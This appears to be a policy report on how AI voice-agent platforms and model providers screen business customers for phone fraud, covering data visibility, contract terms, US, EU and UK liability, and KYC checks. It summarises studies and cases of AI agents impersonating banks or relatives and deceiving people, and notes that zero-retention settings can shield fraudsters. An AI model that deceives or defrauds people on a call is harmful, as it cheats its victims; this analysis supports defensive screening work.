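# Screening business customers of AI agent and voice platforms for misuse at scale

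## Who rents AI agents, and how rented agents are misused

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. It can hold a conversation, send messages or fill in forms on websites. Businesses no longer have to build their own agents, because they can rent ready-made ones from an *agent platform*, including voice agents that hold phone conversations. The business customer that sets up an agent on the platform and decides what it does is the *operator*. Most operators want agents for routine tasks such as confirming appointments, but some want to defraud people or place illegal calls. Screening means identifying those customers, preferably before their agents place any calls.

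### One call, and who sees what of it

For example, a firm that services gas boilers has 2,000 customers due for their yearly check and nobody free to call them. It opens an account with an agent platform, writes a page of instructions (who the agent is, what it may offer, when to hang up), uploads the names and numbers, and starts the calls.

The platform makes only some of the parts itself. Vapi's *Core Models*, a page of technical documentation, describes the company's voice-agent product as a layer that coordinates three modules. A transcriber turns the speech of the person on the line into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. The customer can take each module from a different supplier, for example the language model from OpenAI and the voice from ElevenLabs. A *model provider* is a company whose language or speech model the platform runs on. A telephone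 company supplies the number and carries the call to somebody at home. The platform's customer may also be a *reseller*, which passes its access on to customers of its own. For example, a marketing agency might hold the platform account and run agents for thirty boiler firms.

Only the operator knows the whole of what is going on. Everybody else has a part of it, roughly as follows.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
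|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | The account and payment details, the instructions, the number of calls and, by default, recordings and transcripts | Whether the people on the list agreed to the calls; who stands behind a false company name |
| Language model provider | The text of the conversation | The phone numbers; often the operator's name |
| Voice provider | The agent's lines and the chosen voice | The other half of the conversation; often the operator's name |
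| Telephone company | The numbers, times, lengths and volume of calls | The words |
| Person called | The words, and the number on the screen | Who the operator is; whether the number is genuine |

The platform is best placed to see how its agents are used, and can see this in great detail. For every call, Retell AI, another voice-agent platform, can record the transcript, the audio, the length, the agent's actions in other software, and the reason the call ended. Its list of possible reasons includes codes for a detected scam, a call marked as spam, and a person who asked not to be called again. The platform could learn little about an operator from one such code, but a good deal from a few hundred on a single account.

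The customer partly controls how much of this the platform keeps. Retell AI lets an operator choose a setting that stores only basic facts about each call. Vapi's *Data Flow* guide explains how an operator can go further by using its own servers for transcription, language and voice, and sending all recordings and transcripts to its own cloud storage. The audio still passes through Vapi's software during the call, but afterwards Vapi holds only system logs and usage figures. Hospitals and banks have legitimate reasons to want this arrangement, but it would also appeal to a fraudster. If an operator uses its own account with a model provider such as ElevenLabs, the provider bills it directly and so has a customer record for it, but if the operator uses the platform's account, the provider may know only the platform.

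The person who answers a fraudulent call hears every word, and so has the best evidence that it was a fraud, but has no way of knowing that an agent platform was involved, let alone which one. The complaint therefore goes to a bank, the police, a regulator or the telephone company, which has to trace the call back to the platform account that made it.

A criminal with some technical skill can also do without an agent platform. The security company Group-IB found an example in code that the developer of a Mexican bank-fraud kit had leaked by mistake. The kit's calling module, CallFlow, used OpenAI models to transcribe the victim's speech and write replies, and an ElevenLabs voice to speak them as "Carolina" from the bank. The criminals routed the calls through their own phone server. No company fills the role of Vapi or Retell AI in this set-up, and each remaining supplier has only the information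 in its own row of the table.

### Which operators screening has to catch

The obvious target of screening is the criminal who poses as a business. This person needs an account under an invented or borrowed company name and intends to use the account until someone closes it. "Know your customer" (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and what the service is for, mainly defend against such criminals.

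A real business that breaks calling or consumer law is a different problem, because its identity is genuine. Suppose the boiler firm buys a list of 200,000 people who have never heard of it, keeps calling those who asked it to stop, and has the agent tell people falsely that their warranty has lapsed. The firm is properly registered, and its director will readily show a passport. The only evidence of wrongdoing is in the list, the script and the reactions of the people it calls, so a platform that checks only documents will approve it.

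Then there are honest customers whose accounts do the damage anyway. A thief who gets hold of the firm's password, or of the secret key with which its software logs in to the platform, can place calls under a good name, and the longer the firm's clean record, the more useful the account is to the thief. An honest reseller can be in much the same position if one of its thirty clients turns out to be a fraud. Closing the account stops the calls, but it also cuts off people who did nothing wrong. (Resellers are not always honest. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover AI-powered vishing platform* describes p1bot, a $399-a-month service for scam callers that supplied ElevenLabs voices through its own accounts.)

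Platforms need different evidence to detect each of the three kinds: documents for an impostor, the content of calls for a business that breaks the law, and a sudden change in behaviour for a stolen account.

### Why scale matters

*Vishing* is phishing by voice call, in which the caller poses as someone the victim trusts in order to get money, passwords or codes. A human caller can hold only one conversation at a time, which has long limited the scale of the crime. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), Fang, Bowman and Kang of the University of Illinois showed that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o could carry out the steps of common phone scams on a person playing a gullible victim. The agents succeeded in 36% of attempts, at a cost of under $0.75 per success.

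In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) tested whether 4,100 US adults would believe an AI scam caller. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript of one scam call, then rated the caller and said whether they would comply. The calls used five scam stories, ranging from a message about a credit card to a plea from a sister in trouble. The voices came from six AI systems (Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's voice mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs), with human recordings for comparison. The researchers also interviewed 12 people at length.

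Across all five stories, 16.5% of participants would or might comply. The figure was 36% for the story about a relative in distress, which used a cloned voice. The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed. Listeners rated some AI voices, especially Sesame, about as highly as the human ones.

These percentages are better evidence for comparing tactics than for forecasting how many people would become victims, because they include people who answered "unsure" and nobody in a survey is being asked for real money. A personal emergency works far better than a generic account warning, and using an AI voice makes the caller little or no less persuasive. The nearest parallel that measures behaviour rather than stated intentions is in email. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing* reports a field experiment with 7,700 participants in which AI-generated phishing emails were three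 times as effective as generic ones and cost next to nothing to produce.

The voice study's economic estimate matters more for screening. Heiding and colleagues estimate that vishing with human callers at US wages would lose $27 an hour. Using Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs instead would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour, while the other three systems would still lose money. Building the calling system would take about 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. Earning that back would take 226 days of round-the-clock calling with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini or 655 with Sesame.

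The 226-day figure is for a single phone line, but CallFlow could run 30 calls at once by default. If the profit per line held up, 30 lines would cut the time to about eight days, and a criminal who rents a finished kit doesn't have to pay the engineer. Whether this kind of fraud is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how many calls an account can place at once, which the companies in the chain can control.

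US wages are also a poor benchmark, because many scam workers earn far less. In romance-baiting fraud, workers in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia befriend victims by text over weeks or months, and then senior staff steer the victims into fake cryptocurrency investments. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of these operations between 2022 and 2025. Most had been low-level scammers, and most of those scammers were survivors of human trafficking. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, largely by following scripts.

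Scam work is well suited to language models, but little of it had been automated. From late 2024, the researchers asked about AI in 34 of the interviews, and all 34 insiders reported daily use of ChatGPT, mostly by copy and paste. Workers had it polish their drafts, translate them and suggest replies to a victim's last messages. Actual automation was limited to pilots, such as software that varied the opening "wrong number" text, or machine-written replies that let one worker answer several victims at once. None of the insiders described a scam that ran from start to finish without people. They said this was because trafficked labour was still cheaper than model access.

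AI agents' ability to win trust does not seem to have been the obstacle. In an experiment by the same team, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, one of whom was secretly an AI agent. Each partner then asked them to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of them and the human partners 18%. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so professional scammers might well have done better.

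Most of the AI use in those compounds went through ordinary consumer accounts, with a person at the keyboard, so screening business customers would not have caught it. The insiders described price as the barrier. Gressel and colleagues expect that barrier to disappear as model access gets cheaper and police raids make the compounds harder to run. Syndicates would then need business access to models and the ability to hold many conversations at once, as operators do. CallFlow, part of a kit that went on sale in October 2025, suggests that some criminals were already working this way in voice fraud, although Group-IB's count of more than 1,100 victims covers the whole kit, not just the AI calls.

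Relying on the person who answers the phone to detect AI voices is not a promising alternative. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners heard 16 short scam clips, half of them AI-generated, and correctly sorted human from machine 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. That sample is tiny. In a much larger survey by Heiding and colleagues, participants recognised about 70% of the AI voices but at most 46% of the human ones, which looks more like a general suspicion of callers than an ability to detect AI.

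Little is known about how much money people lose this way. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893,346,472. These made up about 2% of all complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and about 4% of the losses. No earlier edition gave such a figure, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so it is too early to identify a trend.

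The total is also a poor measure of fraud committed with rented agents. Investment fraud makes up $632 million of it, and the AI in those cases can be a fake celebrity video or a machine-written chat as easily as a phone call. "Distress" scams, where a cloned voice imitates a relative, account for just over $5 million. The total also includes only complaints in which the victim noticed or suspected AI, and the FBI warns that many victims don't. Losses to AI-assisted fraud are therefore probably higher, but these data don't show how much of that fraud passed through an agent platform, or through any business account at all.

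The harm is real but its size is uncertain, and the information needed to stop it is split among companies that each see part of the operator's business. The agent platform sees the most but can agree to give up much of that visibility. The model provider may not know the operator's name, and the telephone company doesn't hear what is said on the calls. The open questions are which of these companies should check the operator, when to do so between the opening of the account and the first complaints, and how.

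## What contracts require of operators, and who is liable when they are broken

An operator usually accepts its contract by ticking a box when it opens an account. The contract includes a *usage policy*, which lists what customers may not do with the service. The platform has accepted similar terms from its own model provider, so a boiler firm that rents an agent is at the end of a chain of contracts, each with promises about how the next party down will behave. These contracts determine which companies may cut off others and who pays among them. Statute determines who is liable to regulators and to the people who receive the calls, and the companies can't change that by contract.

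### The clauses that matter

Four sets of terms show the usual clauses. Two are from voice-agent platforms: ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents Terms* (2026) and Vapi's terms of service (2026). The other two are from model providers: Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the business contract for the former xAI's Grok models. In the table, TCPA stands for the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main US law on automated calls, and *indemnity* means a promise to cover somebody else's losses.

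| Clause | ElevenLabs | Vapi | Anthropic | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to call | Operator must have it before the call and keep proof for at least five years | No separate promise, only a ban on unlawful use | General duty to obey the law | General promise that inputs are lawful |
| The customer's own clients | Operator answers for everyone its agents talk to | Own use only, no resale | Must follow the usage policy; no resale without approval | Customer must bind them to equally strict terms |
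| Information | Proof of consent in a complaint or investigation; identity and purpose on request | Truthful registration details | Help in verifying identity and use | Logs and records after a suspected breach |
| Suspension | On reasonable suspicion of fraud or abuse | At once for security or legal risk | On reasonable belief in a violation | After at least two business days to fix the breach; at once for illegal activity |
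| Indemnity | Includes regulators' fines on ElevenLabs | Names the TCPA | Excludes Anthropic's own violations of law | Includes claims over products built on the service |

The promise about consent matters most for illegal calling, because a platform can see a list of phone numbers but not how the operator got it. ElevenLabs spells the promise out by requiring the operator to set up its agent to open each outbound call with the name of the business and the purpose of the call, and to recognise and record any request not to call again.

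ElevenLabs' *TCPA Compliance*, a guide for developers, explains what consent means in the United States. Someone who gave the boiler firm a number for appointment reminders has consented to reminders. If the agent also offers a discount on a new boiler, the call is probably marketing, and the firm needs a signed agreement authorising automated calls with an artificial voice to that number. A web form will do, as long as the box isn't already ticked. In a dispute, the caller has to prove consent.

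Other platforms vary in how much they require of customers and how much they check. Smallest AI makes its customers solely responsible for consent to recording. Bland tells customers in a blog post that they may not use its agents for cold calling, since a stranger can't have consented. Elsewhere, Bland describes software that compares outgoing calls with do-not-call lists and blocks the matches, but tells customers that "ultimate responsibility for compliance rests with you". The software can't show that people who aren't on those lists agreed to be called.

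A *flow-down clause* requires a customer to impose the provider's rules on its own clients. SpaceXSI has the plainest one, which requires its customer to hold enforceable terms with every end user that are "no less protective" than SpaceXSI's own, and to suspend an offending user on reasonable request. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a narrower clause for a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, get express consent before reproducing a real person's voice, and hold their end users to the same rules.

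Flow-down clauses pass the provider's rules on to a platform's clients, but the provider still has no contract with those clients, as SpaceXSI states. If a client breaks the Grok policy, SpaceXSI can block particular inputs, ask the platform to act, or cut off the platform. Vapi instead forbids resale in its standard terms. A marketing agency that runs agents for thirty boiler firms would therefore need a separate agreement with Vapi or risk a breach. An agency without such an agreement has a reason not to tell Vapi about its clients.

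### Which duties are mandatory

Some of the most useful safeguards are recommended, not required. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that operators "consider" giving each user an ID, making users register, and setting up human review of flagged prompts. Passing the IDs to Anthropic is optional, but operators that do so should send them as cryptographic hashes, codes that stay the same for each user without revealing who the user is.

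If a reseller with thirty clients sends the IDs, Anthropic could see that all the fraudulent scripts came from one client and ask the reseller to remove it. Without them, Anthropic might see only that the reseller's account was producing fraud. An operator that ignores the advice to send IDs breaks no rule, but it can still lose its access if its users violate the policy.

Customers have a binding duty to answer questions. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. ElevenLabs can ask for documents on a customer's identity, business and intended use, and can refuse or revoke a phone number if the customer doesn't provide them. These clauses let the platforms check a customer before anything has gone wrong, but don't require them to.

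Rights to inspect an operator's records are weaker. ElevenLabs can demand proof of consent in connection with a claim, complaint, regulatory inquiry or investigation, and the operator may redact irrelevant information. The clause doesn't clearly cover routine spot checks, such as asking a new customer for the consent records behind ten random phone numbers on its list. The calls have usually been made by the time a complaint triggers the clause.

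SpaceXSI reserves a broad right to monitor use, but it also sells a *zero data retention* option, under which it deletes a customer's inputs and outputs within an hour and keeps no copies for any purpose, "including safety, debugging, or legal compliance". Automated checks could still run while a request passes through, but a later investigation would lack most of what it needed, including any conversation to compare with a victim's complaint.

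### Cutting off the operator and recovering the loss

The right to suspend is the most immediately useful, because it stops the calls. Vapi may suspend a customer without notice if the customer's use could bring Vapi "material legal liability", so it would rarely have to wait to stop illegal calling. To terminate an account, Vapi must normally describe the breach in writing and allow ten days to fix it. In that time, an account running 30 calls at a time, each two minutes long, day and night, could place about 216,000 calls. ElevenLabs can also act without notice, and can switch off a single agent or phone number while leaving the rest of the account running.

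Under an indemnity clause, the operator promises to reimburse the platform if a court orders the platform to pay damages over the operator's calls. The TCPA allows the person called to claim $500 per unlawful call, and up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing, so 10,000 calls can produce a claim of $5 million or more. ElevenLabs's clause also covers fines and surcharges from regulators and telephone companies.

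An operator's promise to indemnify Vapi may be worth much less than it appears. Read literally, Vapi's terms cap each party's liability at $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is greater, with no exception for indemnity. An operator that had paid $3,000 in that period could argue that it owed no more than $3,000. Anthropic and SpaceXSI avoid this problem by exempting indemnities from their caps.

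An indemnity also gives a platform little protection against its own wrongdoing, such as knowingly serving a fraudster. Anthropic's terms exclude claims from the indemnity to the extent that they arise from the protected party's own fraud, wilful misconduct or violations of law. Vapi's terms have no such exclusion, but California law governs them, and section 2773 of the state's Civil Code voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act that the person knows is unlawful.

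Fraudsters would be unlikely to pay any money they owed. If someone opens an account under an invented company name, the platform has nobody to sue, even though that person accepted the terms. The contract still gives the platform a clear ground for closing the account if it discovers the fraud, but the terms can't help it do that. A dishonest operator will tick a box about consent as readily as an honest one, so the platform can't use the ticked box to tell them apart.

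A provider can sue a customer whose identity it knows. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes xAI's lawsuit against a man in South Carolina, whom it accused of using Grok to produce child sexual abuse material. The company had never sued a user before, and it was also defending itself against lawsuits claiming that xAI was responsible.

### The Grok Bot terms

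The terms for Grok Bot, an AI agent that can make phone calls, put nearly all the responsibility on the user. According to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), the agent calls businesses for paying subscribers, works through phone menus, waits on hold, negotiates bills and books appointments. It calls from temporary numbers and gives the subscriber a live transcript.

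Under the *Grok Bot Terms* of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, the customer is "the caller of record and solely responsible" for the calls. The customer promises to comply with the TCPA and other calling laws, obtain all consents, and indemnify the provider. The customer is also responsible for actions the agent starts by itself within its permissions, even if nobody intended or foresaw them. The provider accepts liability only for harm caused directly by its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

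One of these promises is that customers will call only people "who have agreed to hear from" them. A restaurant that publishes its number has presumably invited bookings, but it hasn't obviously agreed to hear from a particular stranger, let alone from a synthetic voice. Read strictly, the promise would put the customer in breach on many ordinary calls, and the provider could point to that breach if anyone complained.

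The provider keeps most of the practical control. It supplies the phone numbers and may take them back, block numbers or whole regions, end calls, and suspend calling whenever it likes. Cursor also bans marketing and mass calls, and customers can't turn off the announcement that a virtual assistant is calling. These controls would limit abuse far more than the customer's promise of consent, because they don't depend on the customer's honesty.

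A related feature in the Grok assistant requires the user to approve each call before it starts. According to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users*, the user must also be verified and choose whom to call, and can join the conversation or hang up once the call is under way. Approving every call would make a campaign of 200,000 calls impractical, and it may also affect who legally counts as the caller.

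### When a platform counts as the caller under US law

The TCPA restricts calls to mobile phones and homes that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. Congress passed it in 1991 with recorded messages in mind, not systems that listen and reply. In February 2024, weeks after a cloned voice of President Biden urged New Hampshire voters to skip a primary, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. ElevenLabs accepts that this applies to its own voices. The boiler firm therefore needs consent for its agent's calls, even if the agent converses naturally.

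The 2024 ruling clarified which calls the law covers, but not who makes them when one company writes the script and another company's software dials. Under a 2015 FCC order, a company makes a call if it takes the steps necessary to physically place it, or if it is so involved in placing it that the law should treat it as the caller. Relevant facts include who decides whether to call, whom to call and what to say, and whether a calling platform knowingly allowed its clients to use it for unlawful purposes.

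In its 2015 order, the FCC decided who counted as the sender of invitations texted through two apps. TextMe let its users invite friends by text message, and the FCC treated the user as the sender because the user had to choose the recipients and press send. Glide sent invitations to everyone in a user's address book unless the user stopped it, so the FCC treated Glide as the sender. A service looks more like TextMe if the user approves each call, and more like Glide if an agent with broad permissions decides by itself to phone someone, regardless of who the "caller of record" is under the terms.

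A typical voice-agent platform falls somewhere in between. The operator supplies the call list and the instructions, which suggests the operator is the caller. But the platform's software dials the number and composes the sentences, which the operator may never have read. The more a platform helps with the campaign, for example by supplying the leads or writing the sales script, the harder it is to call it a mere tool.

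In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA in private lawsuits. A judge could therefore reject the 2015 test for who makes a call or the 2024 ruling on synthetic voices. The 2024 ruling looks fairly secure, since a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The 2015 test has less support in the wording of the Act.

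### Liability for assisting a violator

The Telemarketing Sales Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, can make a platform liable for calls it didn't place. The government has to show that the platform gave "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the seller or telemarketer was violating the rule. This liability covers violations of most of the rule's main provisions. Civil penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

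A court applied this test to a supplier in *FTC v. Chapman* (2013). Meggie Chapman provided grant-related services to telemarketers who falsely promised people government grants. The federal appeals court in Denver upheld her liability for assisting the telemarketers, even though she didn't make the calls herself.

The FTC has since used the same clause against companies that supply calling technology. In February 2023 the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, sued Stratics Networks, whose platform delivered "ringless" voicemails, which are recorded messages sent to a mailbox without the phone ringing. The government alleged that customers used Stratics's services to send tens of millions of unlawful messages and calls, many advertising bogus debt relief, and that Stratics knew this or consciously avoided knowing it. Stratics is the closer parallel to an agent platform because it rented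 out a finished calling tool rather than just a phone connection.

XCast Labs, which carried calls over the internet, faced a similar suit in May 2023. The government alleged that XCast had carried billions of illegal robocalls and kept serving the callers after repeated warnings. XCast settled in January 2024. The settlement order imposed a $10 million civil penalty, suspended because the company couldn't pay, and required XCast to screen its customers and stop serving those that broke the law.

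Because the case settled, no court had to decide how many warnings are enough. The settlement does show that, after a failure, the FTC expects more of a company than a promise in the customer's contract. For a small platform, compulsory screening and losing its worst customers might matter more than a penalty it can't pay.

Agent platforms may be more exposed to FTC enforcement than telephone companies. The FTC Act exempts common carriers, companies that carry calls for the public, when they act in that role. ElevenLabs states that it does not operate as a telecommunications provider. This disclaimer helps it avoid telephone regulation, but a company that relies on one would have a harder time claiming the carriers' exemption.

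The Telemarketing Sales Rule also may not cover some vishing calls, because it applies only to campaigns to sell something or collect charitable donations. An agent that poses as a bank's fraud department and asks for a security code isn't obviously selling anything. The caller has committed fraud under other laws, but the rule's clause on assistance may not apply to the platform.

The FTC proposed a rule in February 2024 that could have closed this gap, just after finalising a ban on impersonating businesses and government bodies. The proposal would have extended the ban to impersonating individuals and made it unlawful to supply goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that the buyer would use them for impersonation. Neither extension had become law by mid-2025. "Reason to know" would have been a stricter test for platforms because it covers what a sensible company would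 have realised from the facts it had, even if the platform wasn't deliberately avoiding the truth.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU regulates marketing calls strictly but treats some intermediaries leniently. The ePrivacy Directive, which member states apply through their own laws, requires a company to get consent before using an automated calling system for direct marketing. That duty falls mainly on the company doing the marketing.

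Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required the provider (maker) of an AI system that talks to people to design it so that they know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty applies regardless of what the provider knows about its customers. A fraudster who has the agent introduce itself as "Carolina from your bank" defeats the duty's purpose, and the platform then has to show that its design was adequate. It may be debatable whether the platform or the operator is the provider of an agent that both helped to build.

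The platform might rely on the Digital Services Act to avoid liability for a customer's illegal acts. Under the Act, a company that hosts information for its customers isn't liable for illegal content or activity it doesn't actually know about, provided it acts quickly once it does know. Member states can't impose a general duty to monitor. The Act was written around stored content, so it covers a saved script more easily than a live phone conversation, which it is unclear whether it covers at all.

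The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 likewise require consent for automated marketing calls. They apply both to whoever transmits the call and to whoever "instigates" it, so a firm can't avoid liability by hiring someone else to dial. They also forbid a telephone line's subscriber from allowing the line to be used for unlawful automated calls. A platform that rents numbers in its own name and lends them to operators might count as the subscriber.

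The British rules have a problem similar to the one the FCC solved in 2024, because they refer to communications "comprising recorded matter". An operator could argue that nothing is recorded, since an AI agent's sentences don't exist until the software generates them. That argument would defeat the purpose of the rule, but it is easier to make under the British wording than under the American word "artificial".

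### Whether a knowledge test rewards not looking

Most of these rules make a platform's liability for its customers depend on what it knew. Critics can argue that this discourages platforms from monitoring calls. Suppose the same fraudster uses two platforms, one that keeps transcripts and labels suspicious calls and another that stores and reviews nothing. An investigator would find hundreds of scam warnings in the first company's database and none in the second's, so the more careful company would face the stronger case.

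The clause also covers "consciously avoiding" knowledge. When the FTC adopted it in 1995, the agency explained that these words were for cases in which nobody can prove actual knowledge but the facts point to deliberate ignorance. A company that responds to complaints about a customer by switching off its recordings would be at serious risk of liability.

This answers the objection well for a company that has already been warned. XCast could hardly plead ignorance if, as the government alleged, others kept telling it about the calls. The answer is much weaker for a platform that has had no warning and never built the means to notice misuse, which may be careless but isn't conscious avoidance. Zero data retention is also hard to treat as proof of bad intent, because hospitals and banks ask for it. ElevenLabs reserves the right to control traffic on Reception, its call-answering product, and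 adds that it "has no obligation to monitor your use". A clause like that can't excuse ignoring a known fraud, but it is consistent with a test that imposes liability only for knowledge or deliberate blindness.

Article 7 of the Digital Services Act reduces the perverse incentive not to investigate. A company doesn't lose its protection from liability merely because it looks for illegal content on its own initiative and in good faith, though it still has to act on what it finds. The FTC's "reason to know" proposal would have made it riskier to overlook obvious signs. Neither approach makes a platform check a customer it has no information about, and it has none when a new account opens.

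## Checking who the customer is before giving access

When a customer opens an account, an agent platform gets an email address, a payment card and whatever the customer types into a form. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks should connect these details to a real person who is responsible for the account. Banks have long experience with KYC because the law requires it, and most proposals for AI companies start from the banks' procedure.

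### How a bank would check a voice-agent customer

US banks must identify each customer and, if the customer is a company, the people who own or control it. They must also assess each customer's risk, investigate high-risk customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Egan and Heim (2023) describe these duties in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. An agent platform could follow much the same steps.

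An invented English company, Harrow Vale Heating Ltd, tells the platform that it services gas boilers and wants an agent to remind its customers about their yearly check. In fact, a fraud ring bought the company last month and plans to have the agent pose as a bank. The ring paid a student $200 to be listed as the company's only director and shareholder.

The platform first collects the company's legal name, registration number and address, and the student's name, date of birth and passport. These details give the platform claims to check and the police a name to start from, but they prove nothing until the platform checks them, because the applicant chooses what to enter.

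Verification means comparing those statements with records that the applicant doesn't control. The company register confirms that Harrow Vale has existed for six years. The passport is genuine, and the student's selfie matches it. This would be enough to pass a quick check, but a more careful reviewer would also find that the company has never reported any trading, its director joined last month, hundreds of other companies share its address, and its website is three weeks old. Harrow Vale is a *shelf company*, registered and left idle so that a later buyer would get an old registration date along with the name. Nemeroff (2026), in *The lights are on, but nobody’s home*, warns that fraudsters use such companies to get past outdated KYC processes.

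The next step is to find the *beneficial owner*, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The US Treasury's definition, which Egan and Heim use, covers anyone who holds at least 25% of a company, directly or indirectly, and anyone who exercises substantial control over it. If a woman owns half of a holding company that owns 60% of a heating firm, her indirect share is 30%, so she is a beneficial owner. If five partners own 20% each, none of them reaches 25%, and the platform has to ask who runs the firm.

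The register lists the student as the owner of 100% of Harrow Vale. The leader of the ring is also a beneficial owner under the Treasury's definition, because he controls the company, but no register records that he gives the student orders. A payment card in somebody else's name, or a director who can't say what a boiler service costs, would be better evidence than the register.

The platform then checks the names against sanctions lists, which are government lists of people and companies that others may not do business with. The student isn't on any of these lists, and few ordinary fraudsters are, so a voice-agent platform does this check mostly to comply with sanctions law. The check also causes false alarms when an honest customer has the same name as someone on a list.

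Recording the purpose of the account is the most revealing step here, even though anyone can type "boiler reminders" into a box. A company that has never traded has no customers to remind. British law also requires businesses that work on gas appliances to join the Gas Safe Register, which anyone can search, and Harrow Vale isn't on it. A false trade registration is harder to get than a shelf company. Later, the platform can also compare the stated purpose with the agent's actual instructions.

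Together, these findings would justify a high risk rating for a customer that wants to phone strangers, but none of them proves fraud. Honest people sometimes buy shelf companies to save time, and most new businesses have new websites. A bank would respond to a high rating with *enhanced due diligence*, a closer check reserved for risky customers. It might call the firm on a number it found independently, or ask for past invoices, which a real heating firm could produce in an afternoon.

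The platform should check a customer again when details such as its owner, payment card or number of calls change. Suppose Harrow Vale had been an honest, working firm when it opened its account, and the ring bought it a year later. Even a careful check at the start would have found nothing wrong, and only the change of director would have revealed the sale.

### What AI companies check now

AI companies use parts of this procedure, mostly the early steps. OpenAI describes its rules in *API Organization Verification*, and Anthropic describes its own in *Identity verification on Claude*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a form for customers who want to use Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service. For voice agents, Retell AI describes its rules in *KYC Verification*, and Vapi's rules appear in *KYC issue*, a support thread.

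| Company | What triggers a check | What the customer supplies | Who avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use of certain products, features or models | Legal name, address, tax or registration number and intended use; for a person, a physical ID and sometimes a selfie | Customers who don't need those features; advertisers skip the ID check |
| Anthropic | Use of certain capabilities; routine integrity checks; safety or legal reasons | Legal name, address and registration number, plus the ID and sometimes a selfie of the person acting for the company | Customers whom Anthropic doesn't prompt |
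| AWS | First use of an Anthropic model | Company name, website, industry, intended users and use | Customers who connect through one particular interface |
| Retell AI | Outbound calls, buying phone numbers, text messages | Government ID | Customers whom Retell AI approves from their registration details |
| Vapi | Outbound calls from Vapi's own numbers | Government ID and a selfie | Customers who bring numbers from another company |

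OpenAI's procedure is the closest to a bank's. It may compare a company's details with registration or tax records and screen the company for compliance and other risks. This goes well beyond the April 2025 version, which relied on one person's ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). However, a customer that fails the check keeps its existing access, so the check protects only particular features. A phone scam may not need any of those features, since GPT-4o was enough for the University of Illinois scam agents in 2024.

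AWS gives customers access as soon as they submit the form, which leaves no time for a person to check their answers first. Harrow Vale would describe its boiler reminders, give the address of its three-week-old website and start work.

The two voice platforms sensibly check customers before the first outbound call. But in the support thread, Vapi suggests that customers who can't wait import numbers from Twilio, a company that supplies phone numbers and carries calls, because Twilio does its own verification. The protection this arrangement offers depends on the duties of telephone companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) explains the Federal Communications Commission's May 2026 proposal to expand those duties.

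Resellers are harder to check. According to Weir's *Verifying a business vs. an individual*, when an agency sets up an agent for a client on 365 Agents, another voice-agent platform, the client's own authorised representative must pass the check. Weir attributes this rule to the telephone carriers. The marketing agency with thirty boiler firms would need a representative with a passport from each firm. The platform also collects each business's tax number and a short description of what its agent will do.

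Repeat checks are less convincing. 365 Agents verifies a customer before its first call, when it adds another business, and, in rare cases, when its usage passes a threshold, according to Weir's *Why we verify your identity before you go live*. The platform relies on the customer to report a change of representative. HighLevel, which sells marketing software with voice agents, repeats its check only if a business's ownership or legal details change, according to its *Voice AI Outbound Calling Compliance Checks*. A ring that has just bought a verified company has no reason to report the purchase, so a platform would have to monitor the company register to catch it.

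None of these companies lists the names of a customer's beneficial owners among its published requirements. Since September 2025, however, Anthropic has barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it doesn't serve, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites the risk that governments could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates, so Anthropic needs to identify parent companies abroad, which a customer's name, address and registration number won't always reveal.

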